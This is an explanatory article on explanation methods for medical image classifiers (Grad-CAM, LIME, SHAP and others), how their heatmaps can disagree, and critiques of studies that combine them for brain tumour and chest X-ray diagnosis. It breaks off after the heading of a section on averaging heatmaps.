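# Combining Explanation Methods in Medical Image Classification

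## How explanation methods score an image, and why they can differ

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan or photograph and returns a score for each diagnosis it covers, such as pneumonia on a chest X-ray or melanoma on a picture of a mole. Most are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers in which small filters slide across the image and record where a pattern occurs. Early layers detect simple edges, and later ones detect larger structures. Developers train the network on labelled images, adjusting its weights until its scores match the labels. Chaddad, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable and Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Image Computing*, trained four such networks on brain tumours, skin cancers and chest X-rays. One, ResNet50, reached 86.31% accuracy on the skin images.

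A doctor who sees a classifier's output of "pneumonia, 0.93" cannot tell from the number which part of the X-ray produced it. In *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification*, Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2022) name this as the main reason why clinics seldom use classifiers that match human accuracy. An explanation method scores parts of an image by how much they mattered to a trained classifier's output. A heatmap shows these scores as colours laid over the image. In *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021) phrase the question behind these methods as "Why is the model making this prediction?" They add that a heatmap answers only part of it, because it shows where the relevant regions are but not how they contribute. A red patch over the lower left lung, for example, could reflect the density of the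 tissue, the edge of a shadow or a tube crossing it.

Dozens of explanation methods exist, and they often produce different heatmaps for the same image and classifier. Researchers have therefore proposed using several methods together, hoping that agreement between them makes the explanation, or even the diagnosis, more reliable. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what each method computes.

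### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM makes its heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose that layer as the best compromise because its patterns are complex enough to bear on the diagnosis and it still preserves where in the image they occur. The layer holds a stack of small grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. In VGG, a widely used network, each grid has 14 by 14 cells, so for an image 224 pixels wide, one cell corresponds to a patch 16 pixels wide.

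The method first runs the image through the network and takes the raw score $y^c$ for the diagnosis of interest, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. It then computes gradients: how fast $y^c$ would change if the value $A^k_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of channel $k$ rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a channel gives that channel a single weight,

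$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Finally it adds up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and keeps only the positive part of the result:

$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Suppose two channels have weights 0.8 and −0.3. A cell with values 2 and 1 scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. A cell with values 0 and 3 comes to −0.9, which the last step sets to 0. Software then stretches the small grid to the size of the image, so Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs.

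Both simplifications lose information. Because the method discards negative values, a patch of clear lung that lowered the pneumonia score looks the same as a patch that made no difference. Each channel also has a single weight that applies to the whole image, even where a pattern affects the score in one place and not in another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, notes that these steps can produce heatmaps that misrepresent the prediction, and that a variant called HiResCAM skips the averaging for this reason.

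### LIME

Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which doesn't need this access. LIME hides parts of the image, measures how the score changes and fits a simple model to the results. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives an exact description of the default procedure.

1. An algorithm cuts the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A typical image yields 50 to 100.
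2. LIME makes 1,000 altered copies. For each copy it tosses a fair coin for every superpixel, and fills the ones that lose with their own average colour.
3. The classifier scores every copy.
4. Each copy receives a weight according to how close it is to the original. If a share $t$ of the superpixels is hidden, the weight is $\exp\big(-(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2/2\nu^2\big)$ with $\nu = 0.25$. A copy with a tenth of its superpixels hidden weighs 0.98, one with half hidden 0.50, and one with nine tenths hidden 0.02.
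5. LIME fits a linear model to the weighted results, $\text{score} \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j$, where $z_j$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible and 0 if not. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the importance of superpixel $j$, and the display usually highlights the five largest positive ones.

The way LIME divides an image into superpixels affects which regions it marks as relevant. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, ran LIME on biological images with several superpixel algorithms and found that the selected regions varied strongly between them. Quickshift, LIME's default, gave the poorest match to the areas a human had marked. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in medical images changes the size and shape of the superpixels, and with them the areas LIME marks as relevant. To address this, it lets the user draw the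 regions by hand, which brings the user's expectations into the explanation.

The fill colour can hide an important region. If a superpixel is already an even grey, filling it with its average colour changes the image and the score very little, so its coefficient is near zero however much the region matters. Garreau and Mardaoui derive this from their formula for the coefficients. This is a problem for X-rays, where a dense opacity can be an even grey patch. A fixed colour such as black avoids the problem but produces images unlike anything in the training data, and nobody knows what a classifier's scores mean on such images. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) instead replaced the grey patches with realistic content from an image generator.

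Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs on one image give somewhat different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows, but the number needed for their guarantee rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. This bound is too loose to guarantee stability with 1,000 copies, so users have to check stability by repeating the run. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier's behaviour near the image is strongly non-linear, and more copies would not fix this.

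### SHAP

SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, a rule from 1950s game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are image regions and the payoff is the classifier's score. Imagine starting from an empty image and adding the regions one by one in random order. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment it arrives, over all possible orders. For $n$ regions forming the set $N$, with $v(S)$ the score when only the regions in set $S$ are visible, the value of region $i$ is

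$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the change from adding region $i$ to $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in $S$ are added before it.

The contributions always sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the output for the whole image minus a reference output for an image with nothing visible. If an X-ray scores 0.9 and the reference output is 0.2, the regions' contributions sum to 0.7. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that, among methods that add up region contributions, only Shapley values satisfy this rule while also giving absent regions zero and never lowering a region's contribution when the model changes so that the region adds more to the output.

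That uniqueness holds only for a given definition of $v(S)$, which the theorem does not specify. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the visible regions. In practice, software fills the hidden regions from other images or with a fixed colour, as though the regions of an image were independent of each other. Neighbouring parts of a chest X-ray are not independent, so this can produce images unlike any the classifier was trained on, such as half a heart beside another patient's lung. Sarpong and Commey consider the choice of $v$ to be often the most consequential one in a Shapley explanation.

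Exact computation is impractical for images. Fifty superpixels have $2^{50}$ combinations, about a quadrillion, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around twenty regions. Two common approximations are Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP. Kernel SHAP samples combinations and fits a linear model, much as LIME does, but with the weights that make the result a Shapley value. With ten superpixels, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a copy with one or nine regions hidden, and 0.0014 to a copy with five hidden. LIME's weights are 0.98 for one hidden region, 0.50 for five and 0.02 for nine. Kernel SHAP also forces the fit to match the complete and the empty image exactly, to keep the sum rule. Deep SHAP passes contributions backward through the layers, measured against reference values. This is fast enough to score single pixels, but it treats the non-linear parts of the network as if they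 were linear.

The practical differences between the three main methods look like this:

| | Grad-CAM | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Grid of the last convolutional layer, such as 14 by 14 | One value per superpixel | One value per superpixel (Kernel SHAP) or per pixel (Deep SHAP) |
| Cost per image | One forward and one partial backward pass | About 1,000 forward passes | Often thousands of forward passes (Kernel SHAP); one backward pass per reference image (Deep SHAP) |
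| Randomness | None | Random choice of hidden superpixels | Random choice of combinations (Kernel SHAP) or of reference images (Deep SHAP) |
| Reference image or fill colour | None | Fill colour | Fill colour or reference images |

In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, a large image network. Faster hardware has since reduced that time, but it hasn't changed how many times longer LIME takes than Grad-CAM, which needs only a single pass.

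### Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation

Three more methods recur in the medical studies. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the first, integrated gradients. This method gradually changes a reference image, such as an all-black one, into the real image, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. The pixel scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images, so a different reference image gives a different heatmap.

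SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the sizes of their pixel gradients. This removes much of the speckle from gradient heatmaps, but the user has to choose how much noise to add.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. Each unit splits what it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out that, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, the original rules amount to multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value.

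Several of these methods use similar calculations. Kernel SHAP performs the same kind of fit as LIME, with different weights. For smooth models, Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. When two such methods highlight the same region, they agree partly because their calculations are similar, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

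### An X-ray with two opacities

The following example shows how explanation methods can disagree even when each is calculated correctly. A chest X-ray contains two opacities, one in each lung. The classifier gives a pneumonia score of 1 if at least one opacity is visible and 0 if both are hidden.

The oldest perturbation method, usually called occlusion, hides one opacity at a time and measures how much the score drops. Hiding the left opacity leaves the score at 1, so its attribution is 1 − 1 = 0. The right opacity also gets 0.

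The Shapley value averages each opacity's contribution over the two orders in which the opacities can be added. The left opacity raises the score from 0 to 1 if it is added first, and adds nothing if it is added second, because the score is already 1. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.5. The right opacity's value is also 0.5, so the two values sum to 1, as the rule requires.

LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the four versions of the image. With equal weights, the best linear fit gives each opacity 0.5. If nearly complete images get most of the weight, the coefficients fall towards 0, because the version with both opacities hidden, the only one with a different score, hardly counts. For an image made of these two regions alone, the default weights are 1 for the complete image, 0.50 for each version with one opacity hidden and 0.0003 for the version with both hidden, which gives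 each opacity a coefficient of about 0.001. In a real X-ray cut into 70 superpixels, random sampling hides about half the image in nearly every copy, so the four states of the two opacities get almost equal weight. The default settings would then give about 0.5 again, which means that LIME's result for the same classifier depends on the number of superpixels.

Gradients can also miss inputs that contribute to the output. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs whose output stops rising once their sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either one doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero. Grad-CAM would produce a blank heatmap if the class score were equally flat. Integrated gradients, starting from a reference where both inputs are zero, would include the gradients from before the output levels off and credit each input with 0.5.

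The numbers differ because the methods measure different quantities. A value of 0 is correct for the drop in score when this opacity alone is removed, and 0.5 is correct for the opacity's fair share of the total. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts 26 methods by three choices: how to remove a region, which output to watch and how to summarise the effects. In the two-opacity example, only the third choice differs, and that is enough to produce the disagreement. Colour scales can hide this disagreement because most software stretches a heatmap so that its highest value is bright red. Two opacities with coefficients of 0.001 will then look exactly like two with 0.5.

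If the classifier instead needs both opacities to give a score of 1, hiding either one drops the score to 0, so occlusion credits each with 1. Shapley values still credit each with 0.5. A Shapley heatmap is therefore the same whether either opacity is enough or both are required, while an occlusion heatmap differs between the two cases.

Sarpong and Commey show that changing only the reference image can change the result. Their example is the product $x_1 x_2$ with both inputs at 1, a smooth form of the both-needed case. With the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input 1/2. With the reference (1, 0), where the first input is already present, it gives the first input 0 and the second 1.

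They conclude that a disagreement is informative about the classifier only to the extent that the methods remove regions in the same way and use the same reference. Before reporting a disagreement, researchers should check that both methods explain the same output, divide the image into the same regions, use the same reference and draw enough samples. Occlusion and Shapley values meet these conditions in the two-opacity case, where the gap between 0 and 0.5 shows that each opacity can substitute for the other. Grad-CAM and LIME, which medical papers often compare, use different grids and different ways of removing regions.

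### Faithful, plausible, correct

Discussions of heatmaps tend to conflate three claims, none of which guarantees another. The heatmap is faithful if it reflects what the classifier used, and plausible if it matches what a clinician would expect to matter. The diagnosis is correct if the patient has the disease.

A classifier may learn to recognise a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray because that hospital sent many of the sick patients in the training data. A feature like this, which predicts the label without being a sign of the disease, is called a shortcut. A heatmap that highlights the marker is faithful but implausible, and the diagnosis may well be right. If the heatmap highlights the lung instead, it is plausible but unfaithful, which is worse because it reassures the reader. A heatmap can also be both faithful and plausible when the diagnosis is wrong, for example when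 the classifier responds to a real opacity but scores a tumour as pneumonia.

Plausibility is the easiest of the three to see, and readers easily mistake it for the other two. In *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics*, Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues (2025) show Grad-CAM heatmaps that cover the enlarged heart on an X-ray with cardiomegaly, where a radiologist would look. They still ask for clinical validation, since the highlighted region might reflect a spurious correlation. Comparing a heatmap with a doctor's outline tests only plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the classifier, such as hiding the top-ranked regions and measuring how far the score falls. These experiments have the same fill-colour problem as LIME and SHAP.

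Agreement between methods is a fourth quantity. It compares heatmaps with one another and involves neither the doctor nor the patient. Agreement could be evidence of faithfulness if the methods tended to go wrong in different ways, but they can also make the same mistakes.

### Measuring agreement

Intersection over union (IoU), one of two measures of agreement that appear throughout the literature, compares the regions that two heatmaps highlight. A threshold first reduces each heatmap to a region of highlighted pixels. IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Two regions of 100 pixels each with 50 in common have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33. IoU ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions.

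The threshold strongly affects the result. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum when they turned Grad-CAM heatmaps into regions, whereas LIME's display keeps five superpixels, and regions of such different sizes cannot overlap well even when they share a centre. Larger regions also overlap more by chance. Two random regions have an IoU of about 0.11 if each covers a fifth of the image, and about 0.33 if each covers half. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without the regions' sizes. Researchers also use IoU to compare a heatmap with a doctor's outline, where it measures plausibility.

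Spearman correlation compares rankings and needs no threshold. It orders the regions by score in each heatmap and measures how well the two orders match, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse. Without ties the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between region $i$'s two ranks. If two methods rank five regions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Every rank counts equally, so the order of forty background patches that nobody cares about can outweigh the few regions that matter. Both heatmaps also have to use the same regions. In a comparison of six methods that Sarpong and Commey cite, the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

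### Ways of combining methods

The simplest way to combine explanation methods is to show their heatmaps side by side for the reader to compare, as a study of brain tumour classifiers did. Other researchers rescale the heatmaps and average them into one, as in a study of skin disease. Some give more weight in the average to the methods that score better on faithfulness tests. A more ambitious approach feeds the explanations back into training to change the classifier itself. A malaria study used a vote, counting how many methods supported each prediction. A chest X-ray study tested whether explanations can help detect wrong diagnoses when a classifier is used at a new hospital.

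## Showing several heatmaps side by side: a brain tumour study and its readers

A panel shows the heatmaps of several explanation methods next to the original scan, without merging them or changing the classifier. McGonagle, Farrelly and Curran (2026), in *Explainable AI*, built such panels for a brain tumour classifier and concluded that the panels explain it better than any single method.

McGonagle and colleagues used BraTS 2021, a public collection of MRI scans from 900 brain tumour patients, in which experts outlined each tumour by hand. They cut the scans into two-dimensional slices and kept every fifth one. A slice counted as "tumour" if the experts' outline, called a mask, covered any part of it. Every patient had a tumour, so the slices without one came from the same brains, at levels the tumour didn't reach. The team trained a small convolutional network from scratch on 24,626 slices,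 half with tumour and half without. No patient's slices appeared in both the training and the test data.

The network reached 91.24% accuracy on the test slices. It missed 376 of the 2,729 slices with a tumour and wrongly flagged 96 of the 2,729 without one. McGonagle and colleagues attribute 123 of the misses to poor image quality and assume that the other 253 were partial tumours, where only a small part of the growth is visible in the slice. One of their two research questions was how well a panel explains the classifier's output on slices like these.

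### One job for each method

Each panel shows the scan and the heatmaps from Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP. Grad-CAM is supposed to find the broad region that mattered, and layer-wise relevance propagation is supposed to pick out the pixels within it. SHAP also shows the direction of each pixel's effect, with red pixels pushing the output towards "tumour" and blue pixels pushing it away. McGonagle and colleagues also credit SHAP with "numerical validation" of the features' importance.

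The plan makes sense for resolution, because a pixel map might show whether the classifier responded to a tumour's rim or its core, which a Grad-CAM blob can't. But reading from region to pixel to number assumes that each method refines the one before, when each starts again from the classifier and divides the credit by its own rule. In the X-ray with two opacities, occlusion and the Shapley rule gave different numbers, and both were correct. We therefore can't use a SHAP value, high or low, to check a high score from layer-wise relevance propagation.

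The colours also make the heatmaps harder to compare. McGonagle and colleagues describe deep blue as the area of strongest focus in a Grad-CAM heatmap of a slice with a tumour, but blue in the SHAP heatmap marks evidence against a tumour. A reader who moves from one to the other has to reverse the meaning of the colour.

### A clear tumour and two partial ones

On a slice with a large, bright tumour, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation both highlight mainly the tumour. SHAP's strongest red is there too, but pink and lighter red cover much of the rest of the brain, and 64.73% of the SHAP values support "tumour". McGonagle and colleagues infer that the classifier also uses features elsewhere in the image, but they then cite the consistency of the three methods as a sign that the classifier identified the tumour. These two interpretations are in tension, because if tissue outside the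 tumour contributed much to the output, the other two heatmaps don't show it.

The outline of the brain may be such a feature. Slices near the edge of the brain are smaller and probably contain tumours less often, so size alone could help the classifier guess. One way to test this would be to replace the tumour with ordinary-looking tissue and check whether the score stays high. The study includes no such experiment.

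On a slice with a visible partial tumour, the heatmaps differ more. Grad-CAM highlights the tumour and several other areas, while layer-wise relevance propagation stays mainly on the tumour. In the SHAP heatmap, 67.48% of the values support "tumour". McGonagle and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's spread might indicate uncertainty, and say that layer-wise relevance propagation helps confirm that the classifier detected the tumour. They could tell which heatmap to believe because they had the mask, which they laid over the scan to guide the viewer. A radiologist with a new patient would have no mask to help choose between the conflicting heatmaps.

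The last case is a partial tumour that is hardly visible in the scan but confirmed by the mask. The classifier gave "tumour" a probability of 0.507. Grad-CAM highlights several areas, layer-wise relevance propagation produces a scattered map, and 85.97% of the SHAP values point to "no tumour". McGonagle and colleagues interpret the panel as showing uncertainty and advise looking more closely at the neighbouring slices. This is good advice, but the probability of 0.507 is enough to justify it without the heatmaps.

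| Slice | Grad-CAM | Layer-wise relevance propagation | SHAP values supporting "tumour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tumour | On the tumour | On the tumour | 64.73% |
| Visible partial tumour | Tumour and other areas | Mainly on the tumour | 67.48% |
| Faint partial tumour | Several areas | Scattered | 14.03% |
| No tumour | Broad, no clear focus | Scattered | 20.02% |

By these descriptions, the panel for the faint tumour looks much like the panel for the slice without a tumour. The classifier still correctly classified the faint case as "tumour", though by a narrow margin. A doctor who trusted the heatmaps over the output would have dismissed a real tumour.

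### Counting signs and adding contributions

An output of 0.507 seems inconsistent with 85.97% of the evidence pointing the other way, probably because of how the percentage was calculated. McGonagle and colleagues never define it, but phrases such as "64.73% of the SHAP values" suggest that they divided the number of positive values by the total number of values.

SHAP values sum to the classifier's output for an image minus a reference output, regardless of how many of them are positive. Suppose an image has 100 regions, of which 86 contribute −0.001 each and 14 contribute +0.010 each. The sum is −0.086 + 0.140 = +0.054, so with a reference output of 0.453, the classifier's output is 0.507. So 86% of the values can favour "no tumour" while their sum favours "tumour".

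The percentages might instead be shares of the total contribution, ignoring sign. In the faint case, the negative values would then outweigh the positive ones by about six to one, making the sum negative. That requires a reference output above 0.507. The network called 45% of the balanced test slices "tumour", so its average output was probably below 0.507. This reading therefore fits only if the reference images contained unusually many tumours, and the study doesn't describe those images.

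A count of signs also depends on area. If a tumour fills 2% of a slice and the classifier relies on nothing else, the tumour supplies only 2% of all the values, however large they are. The other 98% of pixels have values close to zero, so their signs depend on small errors in the estimate. A perfect classifier could therefore produce almost any percentage. This may be why the visible partial tumour has a higher share of positive values than the clear one. The sum of the positive contributions, the sum of the negative ones and the reference output would have been much more informative.

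### Testing whether a panel explains more

McGonagle and colleagues support their claim of "superior explanatory power" with the example panels alone. They don't score the heatmaps or test them with readers. None of the combined panels comes from the 376 missed tumours or the 96 false alarms, where a doctor would most need to know what went wrong.

Every tumour slice in the test set has a mask, so some scoring would have been easy. The simplest score is the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a heatmap falls inside the expert's outline. IoU would measure how well the highlighted area matches the whole tumour. With 2,729 slices, either score could have shown whether layer-wise relevance propagation locates partial tumours better than Grad-CAM in general or only in the example slice.

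Such scores would measure only plausibility. The team could also have tested faithfulness by hiding each heatmap's top regions. But that would still compare the methods one by one, and the claim is about the whole panel. Testing that claim requires people, because the panel's value depends on whether it helps its readers. One group would see the scan with Grad-CAM alone and another would see it with the full panel. Both groups would then answer a question with a known answer, such as whether the classifier is right about the slice.

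The study gives some reason to expect mixed results. McGonagle and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may find a combination of methods too complex. They also note that radiologists look through neighbouring slices and several types of MRI image, whereas the panel explains only one slice of one type. When a tumour is faint, seeing the next slice may well help a radiologist more than seeing a third heatmap.

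### Methods that answer separate questions

A panel is easier to read when its methods explain different things. *Explainable Deep Ensemble Meta-Learning Framework for Brain Tumor Classification Using MRI Images* (Kakon, Sazid and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same set of methods but applied SHAP to something different. In the first stage of its system, three large networks, EfficientNetB7, InceptionV3 and Xception, each estimate the probability of a tumour from the MRI image. In the second, LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, turns the three probabilities into a final answer. The system classified 599 of 600 test images correctly.

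Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) and LIME show which parts of the image mattered. SHAP explains the second stage by showing how much each of the three networks' probabilities moved the final answer. Three networks have only eight possible combinations, so the SHAP values can be calculated exactly. InceptionV3 had the largest average effect, followed by EfficientNetB7 and Xception. Their individual accuracies follow the same order, at 99.00%, 98.83% and 98.67%.

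A SHAP value for InceptionV3 can neither contradict nor support a heatmap, because it doesn't indicate where the tumour is. The SHAP result is more useful to a developer deciding which network to keep than to a doctor looking at a scan. Kakon and colleagues take it as evidence that each network makes a distinct, non-redundant contribution, which goes too far, because if the decision trees used two identical networks, both would receive credit.

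The two image methods can still disagree with each other because they may explain different outputs. Grad-CAM++ needs gradients, which decision trees don't have, so its heatmaps explain one of the networks and not the final answer. LIME could explain the final answer, because it needs only inputs and outputs, but Kakon and colleagues describe applying it to the probabilities from the networks. A doctor who compares the two heatmaps should first check which output each one explains. Kakon and colleagues state that they judged the explanations only by visual examples, without IoU or the pointing game.

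### How often researchers check their panels

These two studies are typical in using more than one explanation method. In *Explainable AI in healthcare*, Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies from 2020 to 2025 that applied explanation methods to medical images, diagnosis or rehabilitation. Their tables list two or more methods for 18 of the 36, including 5 of the 10 imaging studies. One study of Alzheimer's disease used four: SHAP, Grad-CAM, occlusion and a method that divides the brain into regions along visible boundaries.

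Only five of the 36 studies mention any evaluation of the explanations or any feedback from clinicians, and none of the five includes a formal evaluation by clinicians or a systematic test of faithfulness. Four of them used a single explanation method, while the fifth, on skin cancer, combined methods. Aravindkumar and colleagues found that many researchers combine methods to cross-check their interpretations. Cross-checking requires a rule for handling differences between methods, but the typical study only shows a few examples and reports the classifier's accuracy.

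Panels with all three main methods, SHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME, seem less common. Haruna, Hassan and Mohammed (2026), in *An Ensemble Explainability Framework for Multimodal Chest X-ray Disease*, counted four studies out of 30 that used them together. That figure is rough, because the same review puts the share of studies with Grad-CAM at 97% in one place and 39% in another.

### What data scientists do when explanations disagree

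If the heatmaps in a panel differ, someone has to decide how to interpret the differences. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of how often explanation methods disagree and how people respond. Earlier studies compared the rankings that different methods produce, but didn't examine what users count as a disagreement.

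Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought the raw values of different methods could not be compared, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. In an image, a feature is a pixel or a superpixel.

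The team turned these answers into six measures. The basic one, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the sets of the $k$ features with the largest values, ignoring sign, then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}.$$

Three stricter versions count a shared feature only if it has the same sign, the same rank, or both. Suppose one method ranks five superpixels A, B, C, D, E, and all five raise the score. Another method ranks them B, A, C, F, G, and here C lowers the score. They share A, B and C, so feature agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Only A and B have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 0.4. Only C has the same rank, so rank agreement is 0.2. No superpixel matches in both rank and sign, so the strictest measure is 0. For superpixels of equal size, the IoU of the two highlighted areas would be 3/7,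 or 0.43.

The remaining two measures compare how two methods rank whichever features the user cares about. One is the Spearman correlation between the rankings, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

In a panel like the one for brain tumours, SHAP can mark a patch as evidence against a tumour, while Grad-CAM discards negative values and leaves such a patch blank. Sign agreement between the two therefore cannot be computed in full, and a reader who takes a blank patch as neutral may be mistaken.

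Krishna and colleagues then applied six explanation methods to tables of personal data, news articles and 1,449 ordinary photographs. On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no rank correlation (0.001).

Neither number transfers directly to medical heatmaps. LIME and Kernel SHAP perform nearly the same calculation, and here both ranked the same regions, which came from hand-drawn outlines of the objects in each photograph. Such outlines usually divide a picture into only a few regions, which makes agreement easier. The gradient methods had to rank every pixel, and a shift of a pixel or two, which no viewer would notice, can change such a ranking a great deal. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of disagreement depends on how finely the methods divide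 the image.

To find out how people choose between conflicting explanations, they showed pairs of them to 25 participants from universities and companies. The explanations concerned a network that predicted whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring program, rated a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low, based on seven features such as age and number of earlier offences. When participants saw a disagreement and picked a side, they gave three main kinds of reasons. In 33% of cases they preferred one method in general, because of its theory or because it was newer. In 32% the explanation matched their intuition better. In 23% they considered LIME and SHAP the right tools for tabular data. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and chose a method that multiplies each gradient by the input value 7.0% of the time.

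Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or offered no way to resolve a disagreement. This much-cited figure comes from the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as choosing the easiest method to use, five didn't know what to do, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much, but it is striking that so few experienced users thought of testing the explanations against the model.

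Hospitals should worry most about readers choosing between heatmaps by intuition. A radiologist who suspects a tumour in the left temporal lobe will tend to believe the heatmap that highlights that area because it looks plausible, and having more heatmaps makes it easier to find one that does. Suppose each heatmap has a 30% chance of covering the suspicious area for reasons unrelated to the tumour. With three independent heatmaps, the chance that at least one covers it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Unless the reader decides in advance how to treat disagreement between heatmaps, showing several can make a mistaken suspicion look confirmed more often than showing one would.

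### Heatmaps in front of clinicians

Findings from data scientists at finance companies working with loan data may not apply to doctors reading MRI scans. Almost all experiments with clinicians show one explanation at a time. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rates only eight of the studies it covers (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

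In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs under three conditions in sequence. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own and 87.7% when they also saw the AI's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad heatmap raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant. Across 875 readings, that 0.8 percentage points is about seven extra correct answers, and practice could explain some of these because the heatmap came last.

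Another of the eight studies compared explanation methods with 118 participants who were not medical experts. Each participant was randomly assigned to see LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or counterfactual images, which are altered versions of a scan that would change the classifier's answer. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Because each person saw only one kind of explanation, the experiment can't show how people respond when two explanations conflict.

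The review also covers a survey of 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM highly for trust and ease of understanding. These ratings are hard to interpret without a measure of accuracy, because a heatmap that makes doctors trust a wrong diagnosis would also score well.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this danger in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each case came with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. Some predictions came from an ordinary AI model and others from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians saw only the predictions, and the other half also saw image-based explanations.

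| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations reduced the damage by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The data are compatible with anything from a small harm to a moderate benefit. Even a benefit at the upper end of the interval would not have offset the 11.3-point drop caused by the biased model.

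The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians saw these explanations, but most of the harm from the biased AI remained. This limits what a panel of heatmaps could add. A second faithful method would have highlighted much the same features, and agreement between the two could have made the model look more trustworthy to anyone who didn't recognise those features as irrelevant.

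Few studies show clinicians several explanations of the same image, even in 2025 and 2026. Zuo, Wu and Diao built a brain tumour classifier called BT-XAI, explained it with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and had radiologists review the results. Such a review can establish whether the heatmaps look medically sensible. To find out whether three heatmaps help more than one, researchers would have to compare radiologists who see all three with radiologists who see only one, on cases that include wrong predictions and conflicting heatmaps. None of the clinician experiments described here makes that comparison.

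The number of readings needed would depend on the size of the effect. If a panel raised accuracy from 88% to 93%, about 540 independent readings in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the gain. For a gain as small as the neurosurgeons' 0.8 percentage points, each group would need about 26,000.

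## Averaging heatmaps into one: the argument and a skin disease study

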